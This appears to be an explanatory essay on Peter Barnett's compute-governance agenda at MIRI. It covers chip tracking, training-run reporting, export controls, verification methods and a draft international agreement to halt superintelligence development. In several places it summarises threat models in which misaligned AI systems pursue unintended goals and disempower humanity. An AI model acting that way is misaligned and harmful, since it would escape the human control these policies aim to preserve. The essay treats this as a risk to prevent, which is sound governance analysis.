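# Peter Barnett on compute governance and the verification of AI agreements

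## Who is Peter Barnett, and why does he want to govern AI through its chips?

Compute governance means controlling specialised AI chips, and the factories that make them, to influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments already do this in a mild form. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and some governments subsidise computing power for researchers outside the big technology companies. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants them to go much further. He thinks governments should keep the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere at once, and that controlling the chips is the main way to do it.

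Barnett's background is in physics. He has a master's degree from the University of Otago and published research on quantum optics and quantum fluids, according to his MIRI staff biography, *Peter Barnett*. In 2022 he joined the first cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He also worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley on reward learning, roughly the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want. In December 2022 he moved to MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that dates from 2000, where he first worked on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. MIRI turned towards policy from mid-2023, and Barnett is now a founding researcher of its Technical Governance Team. He works there on strategy and on governance plans to prevent catastrophe, according to MATS's *Peter Barnett*. He has written most of his work on the subject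 with colleagues.

### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" refers both to chips and to the amount of calculation they do. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is operations per second, which measures how fast hardware is. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a reference, performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Ten thousand of them running at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. One thousand of them would take 1,000 days to reach the same total. A training compute threshold is a number above which a developer must report a training run, accept monitoring or not start at all. It is set in FLOP so that developers can't avoid it by training more slowly.

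Training an AI model takes far more chips than inference, which is running the finished model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the hardware for training a frontier model (one at or near the state of the art) at 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and the hardware for running it at a single cluster of only a few. If one copy needs eight chips, for example, the 10,000 chips that trained the model could run 1,250 copies at once, and a thief who had stolen the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could run a copy on eight.

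Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett reports published estimates that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 10,000 chips 100 days, then two years later the same job would take 100 days on about 1,100 chips at the slowest of these rates, or on three chips at the fastest.

### Four scenarios and an off switch

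Barnett gives his fullest account of why governments should care about this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda he wrote with his MIRI colleague Aaron Scher. They describe four risks. They worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals disempower humanity and probably kill everyone. The other three are misuse, such as by terrorists who want a biological weapon; war between great powers over AI; and lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship that nobody can later undo. In the agenda, Barnett and Scher speak for the Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole.

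They then describe four directions the world could take and rate each against the four risks. The ratings are their own judgement and follow mostly from how they describe each scenario.

| Scenario | What happens | Control over chips that it requires | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States jointly build the means to stop frontier AI, and eventually use them | Locating AI chips worldwide, monitoring their use, watching for secret chip production | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
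| US National Project | Washington races to build superintelligence and to control AI development everywhere | Export controls tight enough to keep rivals short of chips; perhaps pooling chips at home | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on much as they do now | Little beyond export controls and some reporting | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold back each other's AI by threatening to wreck it | A clear view of rivals' data centres; perhaps dismantling some of them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

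Superintelligence here means AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity. Barnett and Scher think racing to build it under a US National Project would be reckless, because safety problems take time to notice and solve, and a project in a hurry will solve only the easiest ones. If the resulting system has the wrong goals, it does not matter much which country built it.

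They object that nobody has explained how Light-Touch ends well, and they doubt that governments will leave companies alone once private products can help design weapons. Threat of Sabotage resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors. It stays stable only if each side can detect and disrupt a dangerous project faster than the other can finish it. Even a stable standoff between the United States and China would leave both free to build a misaligned system for commercial reasons.

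They prefer the Halt, a global moratorium on frontier AI, possibly for decades, until researchers understand these systems well enough to continue safely. They accept that the political will for this does not exist, so they mainly ask governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a halt, and to decide later whether to use it. A government that doesn't share their views on misaligned AI could still want this machinery because of terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities.

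This seems the strongest part of the agenda, though the authors describe the Halt as hard to implement, slow to deliver the benefits of AI and "not a complete strategy". They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as precedents, but concede that neither fits well, since AI will be extremely useful to economies and armies before its development has to stop. A would-be dictator might also like to inherit central control over computing. To address this, they propose a treaty that binds its members equally and that the members enforce collectively, which they consider less dangerous than a halt imposed by one country that has already won the AI race. They still rate the lock-in risk of the Halt, their preferred option, as middling.

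Barnett's personal view goes further than the request. In an undated note on the Effective Altruism Forum, he urged people in AI safety to focus on stopping the growth of AI capabilities "as soon as possible", even without a full plan for what comes next. Others have since taken the more modest position. In August 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, makes the same distinction between preparing to slow down and actually doing it. Until recently, he had thought a forced slowdown would be premature.

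### Why chips

An off switch has to act on something AI developers need, and they need data, algorithms, compute and people who can put these together. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for governing compute, and Barnett relies on that case. Chips are physical, so a supplier or a state can deny them to someone. An inspector can count them and work out how much calculation they can do. Thousands of them in one building draw a lot of power, which makes a large cluster hard to hide.

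A small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett thinks this makes new chips considerably easier to track than the ones already sold. Even so, most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett points out that this share can mislead, because the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters. If the world had ten million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 100,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run.

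Sastry and colleagues stop well short of Barnett's conclusion. They don't recommend a particular policy, and they disagree about which policies would be desirable. They also want to exempt small-scale computing and use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

Barnett's own addition is the argument that it is easiest to intervene before a dangerous model is trained. He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to build a model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. The definition is deliberately broad because a system that only speeds up AI research may produce a dangerous successor. Before such a model exists, a government has to watch clusters of many thousands of chips. Once it exists, the government has to worry about every cluster big enough to run it, which may have only a few chips.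 A developer's promise to delete the model would not be enough, because training leaves copies of the weights across many machines and there is no known way to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone. But intervening before training requires somebody to judge a model's danger before anyone has built it. Barnett, who advises acting early, admits that nobody currently knows how to do this reliably.

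In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examined which technical measures five proposals by other people would need. All five required substantial control over compute, by tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. One proposal would have states stop producing new AI chips, on the grounds that the hardware for truly dangerous AI may not exist yet and that rivals can easily check whether a huge factory is idle.

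This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three chose plans that all involve halting dangerous AI to some extent, and they wrote two of the five themselves. The exercise does show that much of the equipment is missing. They rate the tracking of chip shipments as ready for use, but say that location tracking built into the chips doesn't yet have even a working prototype.

### How much depends on expecting catastrophe

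All this rests on the premise that AI development, left to itself, probably ends in disaster. Barnett and Scher state this premise without arguing for it at length, and refer readers to earlier work, some of it Barnett's own. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) consider AI systems that could carry out science on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would require overcoming many new and varied obstacles. They argue that such systems will likely pursue goals nobody wanted, even if their developers take significant countermeasures. In *The Problem*, MIRI similarly calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments step in to halt development.

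Many people who take the danger seriously would not go that far. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to the philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 40% and favours many partial measures. Having an off switch still seems sensible if the risk is 20%, or even 5%, but a moratorium lasting decades is much harder to justify if the risk is near 1%.

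Two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who regard AI as a "normal" technology, offer a more thorough rejection. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that people will misuse AI but deny that this calls for exceptional controls. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable, they say, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since its core techniques are well known and freely downloadable models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that tried to stop AI from spreading would have to license models and restrict their release, and its demands would keep growing. They would rather build resilience, for instance by helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

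Barnett and Scher had responded to a similar proposal the year before. They argued that defence has to succeed in every field where AI helps an attacker, and they expected some weapons, especially biological ones, to be much easier to make than to defend against. Threats of retaliation would not make up for weak defences, because some attackers are willing to die.

In the dispute over the missing bottleneck, the two sides are partly answering different questions. The lag of a few months is how long others take to catch up with a moving frontier. Barnett wants to stop the frontier, which would leave no new capability to copy. Kapoor and Narayanan are also writing here about misuse, so their essay largely leaves his main worry, loss of control, unaddressed. But they warn that a single breakthrough in cheap training could break any regime that depends on one chokepoint, and Barnett agrees.

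A government might also choose a policy between resilience and a moratorium, such as slowing AI development or requiring developers to use particular safety techniques. Barnett argues that these policies need largely the same infrastructure as a halt. The state must be able to monitor training within its borders to know whether developers are complying. If it slows down alone, it risks falling behind its rivals, so it will want to check on them too, and they will want to check on it. He makes an exception for governments that settle for much less assurance. If they rely mainly on legal liability, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks, he accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may have no direct use.

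## What does he want the United States to do now?

Barnett asks Washington for much less than the moratorium he would like to see. He wants officials to know who is training the largest models and where the chips are, so that a later government could stop AI development if it decided to. *The Closing Window* describes the costs of this as relatively small but gives no figures. He considers this urgent because much of what worries him is hard to undo. A state can't easily recall chips that smugglers have scattered across the world, and nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, so the number could get that high without warning.

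### Registering large training runs

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed something close to one of his requests. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, wanted companies to report their largest AI projects, as President Biden had ordered the year before. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covered any company that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP, acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, or planned to do either within six months. Such a company would have to notify BIS every quarter but would not need permission to train a model. BIS would then send questions about the project, its security, the ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

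If an H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, the cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11.6 days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be well below the cluster threshold, but its owner would still have to report a training run that lasted more than about 116 days at full speed. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies, and possibly none, exceeded the thresholds.

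MIRI (2024) supported the proposal in a comment that Barnett signed with his colleague Lisa Thiergart. They thought quarterly reports were about right, but noted that a company could file its report, decide a week later to train a very large model, and not have to tell BIS for almost three months. They asked BIS to require prompt notice of such unplanned runs, for example within one business week, which would also remove any temptation to start a risky run just after filing. They also recommended that BIS shorten the reporting interval if training runs became shorter.

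They also wanted far more information about clusters. Operators would report each cluster's location, power use and planned expansion, the number and type of its chips, and the recipients of any hardware they sold. They would also report customers who bought a lot of compute, including some below the threshold, since a developer might split up its work to avoid reporting. Operators would have to explain how to shut the cluster down and who had the authority to do it. Barnett and Thiergart mention a fire at a French data centre where it took three hours to turn off the electricity because the site had no universal cut-off. AI developers would describe their procedures for stopping a dangerous project and say whether they had practised them.

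This goes well beyond what BIS intended. BIS justified the rule by the needs of the defence industry, under a law that lets the government survey industrial capacity. It expected new respondents to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them. Reporting full chip inventories and customer records would surely take longer. A central file on where the big clusters are and how their owners protect them would also be a valuable target for foreign spies.

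Barnett and Thiergart accepted the last point but didn't see it as a reason to collect less information. They proposed tiers of secrecy. The top tier would cover important algorithmic discoveries, the locations of model weights and cybersecurity details, with protection comparable to that for weapons designs. Selected agencies could see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and harmless general information could circulate more widely. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on BIS being able to keep the top tier safe from other governments.

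Barnett and Thiergart acknowledged in their comment that training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because developers can improve a finished model by training it a little more on a particular skill, giving it tools, or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Algorithms also improve, and they wrote that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in September 2024 would take only about 10^25 by December 2026, and its developer would not have to report it. They asked BIS to revise the thresholds regularly but to keep using compute, because it seemed the best measure available. A company can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, whereas it can't test for dangerous capabilities until it has a model.

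BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Proving where a chip is

Barnett wants the next generation of AI chips to include a mechanism that checks their location, because even a good register only records where companies say their chips are.

The best-known method for locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 km per second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × *t* / 2 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 km. Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a buyer in Singapore, who moves it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away. The chip would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore,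 whatever software the buyer installed. The buyer could delay replies to make the chip look farther away, but couldn't make it look nearer.

The key is the weak point, because if the buyer extracted it and put it into another device in Singapore, that device would respond on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Barnett therefore wants the mechanism to be tamper-resistant. He also wants it always on, so that a chip has to keep proving its location in order to work. If an owner could switch the mechanism off, the government would learn very little from a missing response, since the chip might be in a warehouse, broken, or training a model in a hidden data centre.

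In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated this kind of tracking low for readiness, and shipment records and data-centre inspections high. The high rating means only that there is no technical obstacle, and paper records can still fail badly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire describes how Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was a Singaporean firm on paper. It is now accused of diverting chips to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. In December 2026, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he did not give a number.

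The low rating for tracking in hardware looks somewhat dated. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. The US chip industry's trade association told Congress in March 2026 that tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsors the tracking bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since said it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips for US audits. Barnett needs a mechanism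 that could withstand a determined state, and none of these developments provides one.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location mechanisms could make American chips easier to attack. I expect this risk to matter more for Barnett's design than for a simple tracker.

If a chip must pass a location check to keep working, an attacker who blocks the check or a fault in the servers that perform it could shut down a hospital's or an army's computers. Barnett offers no answer to this problem in *The Closing Window*.

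The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, comes closest to what Barnett wants. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms for advanced chips sent abroad. But Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location checks by signal are only one of about four options in the version a House committee passed in March 2026. The department could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead, and a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips before they arrive.

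The bill also covers only exported chips, while most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres. That makes sense if the aim is to stop smuggling, but if the government wanted to be able to halt its own companies, the bill would leave out most of the hardware.

### Export controls for a different purpose

Barnett supports some export controls because they keep chips traceable, whereas most supporters of export controls want the United States to stay ahead of China. McGuire, for instance, considers it critical to preserve the American lead.

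He would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that advanced factories stay few and easy to monitor. At a minimum, he says, governments should let this equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime. He wants stronger action against smuggling because smuggled chips may leave no formal record. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, and they could rent computing power over the internet instead. A university that rents 500 chips can do much the same work as one that owns them, but the chips stay in a large data centre that the government already knows about.

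This last proposal would make small companies and small countries more dependent on a few cloud providers, several of which also develop frontier AI. Barnett doesn't discuss this drawback, though he lists the growing political influence of AI companies among the things that could make restraint impossible.

A government that wants to beat China and one that wants to keep track of chips would favour similar policies on smuggling and equipment, but very different ones on cloud access. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also stops Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips that they are barred from buying, which the Council on Foreign Relations article welcomes as closing a major loophole. Someone who mainly wanted to know where the chips were might prefer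 the renting to continue, because the chips would stay outside China in a data centre that somebody else could inspect or switch off.

Since a rule change in January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, case by case. Barnett doesn't discuss the H200 in *The Closing Window*, but he counts legal sales as well as smuggling among the ways chips spread. A licensed sale at least leaves a record of the buyer, but American officials can't check on chips in China without Beijing's consent.

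Supporters of looser controls argue that Chinese customers who can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. Even the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location tracking, accepts that broad restrictions increase demand for Chinese alternatives. It presents tracking as a way to export more chips safely. The argument for looser controls should trouble Barnett more than it troubles most supporters of export controls. If restrictions on chips help China build a large chip industry, the supply chain he wants to keep narrow will widen, and the new factories will be in the country where Washington would find them hardest to monitor. Controls on chipmaking equipment are his best protection against this, but they have to hold for a long time.

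Congress may soon tighten both kinds of control. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal. The MATCH Act is closer to Barnett's concerns. It would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

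Party leaders plan to attach both bills, along with the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. One advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. None of the three had become law by 5 December.

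### Oversight at home and talks with China

US policy is much further from Barnett's remaining requests, which mostly concern what American companies do at home. He wants the government to fund research on how to monitor chips, or to require manufacturers to do it. The aim is to distinguish training from inference, so that a government could stop the training of new models while letting people keep using existing ones. Without such a method, it might have to switch the chips off, which would make a halt far more expensive.

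He also wants AI companies to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, with particular attention to progress in automating AI research. If reports aren't enough, he suggests outside audits, interviews with staff, or inspectors who work permanently at the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's do at power plants. He admits that current tests often miss important abilities and that test scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. The government could therefore receive all these reports and still not know when to step in.

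Employees may notice dangers that the tests miss, and Barnett wants the law to protect those who speak up. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a whistleblower bill. It would create a programme at BIS to encourage people to report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill would not help an engineer who believed that an employer was training a dangerous model. A 2025 California law, SB 53, does protect some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

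Lastly, Barnett proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. Each side would then have some idea of whether the other was approaching something dangerous, and both would get used to exchanging information before they tried to negotiate inspections. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that when Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the argument in Washington was about export controls, with Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi. The chip bills now before Congress would give American officials more information about chips abroad, but would give China none about the much larger number in the United States.

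## How would states check that a limit on AI training was being kept?

If the United States and China told each other where their largest data centres were, each would know only what the other had chosen to declare. A binding limit on training would need better evidence, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which Barnett co-wrote with three others, surveys ways to get that evidence. It considers two violations, a training run that breaks the agreed limit and a data centre that breaks the rules on size or location. A good method would reliably detect either one before the violator gained a meaningful lead. The paper describes ten methods and groups them by whose cooperation each needs.

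| Method | Cooperation needed | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | None | Large data centres and chip factories, from their buildings and heat | Build underground; pump the heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | None | Either violation | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | None | Large clusters; perhaps unusually heavy use of a known one | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
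| Customs data | None | More chips arriving than declared sites need | Make chips at home; use old ones |
| Financial intelligence | None | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Data-centre inspections | Suspected state | Number and type of chips; training too, if the chips keep logs | Hide hardware; doctor the logs |
| Chip-factory inspections | Suspected state | How many chips a factory makes, and of what kind | Hide a production line |
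| Inspections of AI developers | Suspected state | Forbidden code and methods | Move the work to an unregistered organisation |
| Location tracking in chips | Chip manufacturers | Where chips are gathering | Alter the chip; fake its location |
| Automatic reporting by chips | Chip manufacturers | Too many chips linked together, or forbidden operations | Alter the chip's built-in software |

The first five methods are much better at finding data centres than at detecting training runs. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that size is hard to disguise. But satellite images can't show whether a known data centre is running a chatbot or training a new model to replace it. Even inspectors inside the building would probably need trustworthy activity logs from the chips to find out.

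Wasil and colleagues expect each method to catch violations that others miss. That is reasonable against a careless cheat, but a determined state could defeat several methods at once. An underground site beside a power plant, filled with domestically made chips, would evade satellites, energy monitoring and customs data. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team designs such evasions and another tries to detect them.

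### An agreement on paper

In November 2025, Barnett and three MIRI colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes the full text of a possible agreement. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime.

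The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. These two would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and adjust the detailed rules, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use even if they exceed the cap, but developers could train them further by at most 10^23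 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions, such as for self-driving cars or medicine.

Nobody can enforce a cap on training FLOP without knowing where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would therefore have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

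The 16-chip threshold is consistent with the training cap. If developers train with less precise, 8-bit numbers, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice its usual speed. If a training run gets half of that in practice, 16 chips contribute about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, someone with 16 unregistered chips could train a model that should have been monitored (10^22 FLOP) in about 7.3 days, but would need about two years to train a forbidden one (10^24 FLOP).

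With 100 hidden chips, the same calculation gives 117 days, and with 1,000 it gives 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and draw about 11 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, Scher and Barnett acknowledge that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

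The timetable has a similar problem. The draft gives states 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years to track down those with fewer than 100 chips. A hidden cluster of 50 chips would pass the training cap in under eight months. One such run might do no harm, because the authors set the cap below the level they expect to be dangerous. For small clusters, the agreement therefore relies more on that margin than on detection.

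Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared data centre. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Coalition members could buy chips from each other fairly freely but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to join.

Inside the declared data centres, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model exchange far more data than chips running one, so connecting the chips with slow cables would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Operators would also declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors could re-run the declared jobs and compare the results. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

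The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, by the authors' estimate, so monitoring the most important researchers may be feasible. It would be much harder to notice a few researchers pursuing an unfamiliar approach on ordinary computers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examined over 20 ways to check such limits and warned that evaders could use the research as a guide.

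### Why the cap is so low

California's SB 53 and the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Developers who exceed these thresholds take on extra duties. Scher and Barnett would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the BIS threshold. A run of that size cost around a million dollars in 2025, and some freely downloadable models had already exceeded the cap. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

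Scher and Barnett chose a low number mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as training compute grows, but not whether the model will be able to do AI research by itself, and they hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. Scher and Barnett also thought the frontier models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. And they expected any agreement to be a year or two away, by which time 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a more capable model.

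This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't explain why the cap should be 10^24 in particular. Scher and Barnett call the figure their best guess and admit that they are gambling on it being low enough. A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is far less conspicuous than one of 10^26 on 100,000. They acknowledge this but chose not to give it much weight.

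### What inspectors could use today

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett and colleagues rated many tools besides chip tracking. A low rating means the tool has no working prototype or that nobody has defined important parts of it.

Whistleblower channels, espionage and tracking leading researchers all rate high, as do data-centre controls such as kill switches and limits on the connections between chips. Inspecting chip factories and defining which research to ban both rate medium. Controls built into the chips themselves rate low, as does checking that a new chip contains the controls it is supposed to have. AI systems that could audit a developer without exposing its secrets don't exist yet.

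Most of the verification tools that are ready require spies or people on site. Many of those still to be developed would let a rival check compliance without seeing anything confidential. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This makes an early agreement possible, but only between governments that will let each other's inspectors in.

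Some of Barnett's MIRI colleagues are working on the missing tools. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a program by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that recognises training from a chip's memory and power use. It also describes a device by Naci Cankaya and colleagues that records all data entering or leaving a cluster in a form auditors can check but not read. Cankaya also showed that auditors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, which removes the small numerical differences in which a cheat could hide information.

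In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and their many co-authors, including Scher, are more cautious about what states can do now. They deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that training works well when spread over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses. On these assumptions, states can't yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

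One of their two designs uses simple devices attached to the data centre's network. They prefer this to new mechanisms inside the chips, because nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. As data pass through, each device produces a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, that matches only those data. The operator later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Software there confirms that the data match the string, tests whether the computation broke the rules and releases only the result. The devices might take only months to develop, but it is less clear how to build a neutral data centre that no government could break into.

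Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately. Both groups could be right, because the MIRI draft lets inspectors shut down any chips they can't check. If there were many such chips, states might have to give up a lot of ordinary AI use until the better tools arrived.

### Stopping chip production instead

Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on chip production that would avoid many of these problems. They cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Most of the chips needed for that growth don't exist yet, and only a few dozen advanced factories could make them. They think stopping those factories might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips.

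A rival could check the moratorium from outside, because satellite images and electricity use would show whether a factory had shut down. Nobody would need to inspect code or work out whether a chip was training a model. A state could impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, though Barnett and colleagues expect the main effect of that possibility would be to encourage rivals to cooperate.

A moratorium on chip production gets less useful the longer states wait. At the forecast rate, starting it two years later would leave ten times as much computing power in the world. The simple check also works only if the factories close completely. Some of the same production processes make smartphone chips, and if governments wanted to keep making those, inspectors would have to go inside the factories to see which chips were being produced. Scher and colleagues considered a production ban for their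 agreement but preferred to let production continue under monitoring, because the chips would be valuable for permitted uses.

### Secrets, force and the way out

A government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at a military site, but the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive facilities, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair, and that spies may be unable to see inside military facilities. They hope insiders would report a secret project, and the draft would require members to offer those insiders asylum.

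Nuclear arms control shows that rivals sometimes accept intrusive inspections. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year, during which inspectors could confirm the number of warheads on a missile. The earlier START I treaty also provided for continuous monitoring at some facilities. These are good precedents for counting chips, but less good for checking what the chips do, because that may expose valuable code or personal data. The closest parallel to such checks is probably START I's requirement that each side share almost all the sensor data from its missile tests. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that how much intrusion governments will tolerate may depend on how dangerous they think AI is.

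The draft would also require countries to grant inspectors access to suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. Even if American spies found a secret Chinese project, China could veto any formal response.

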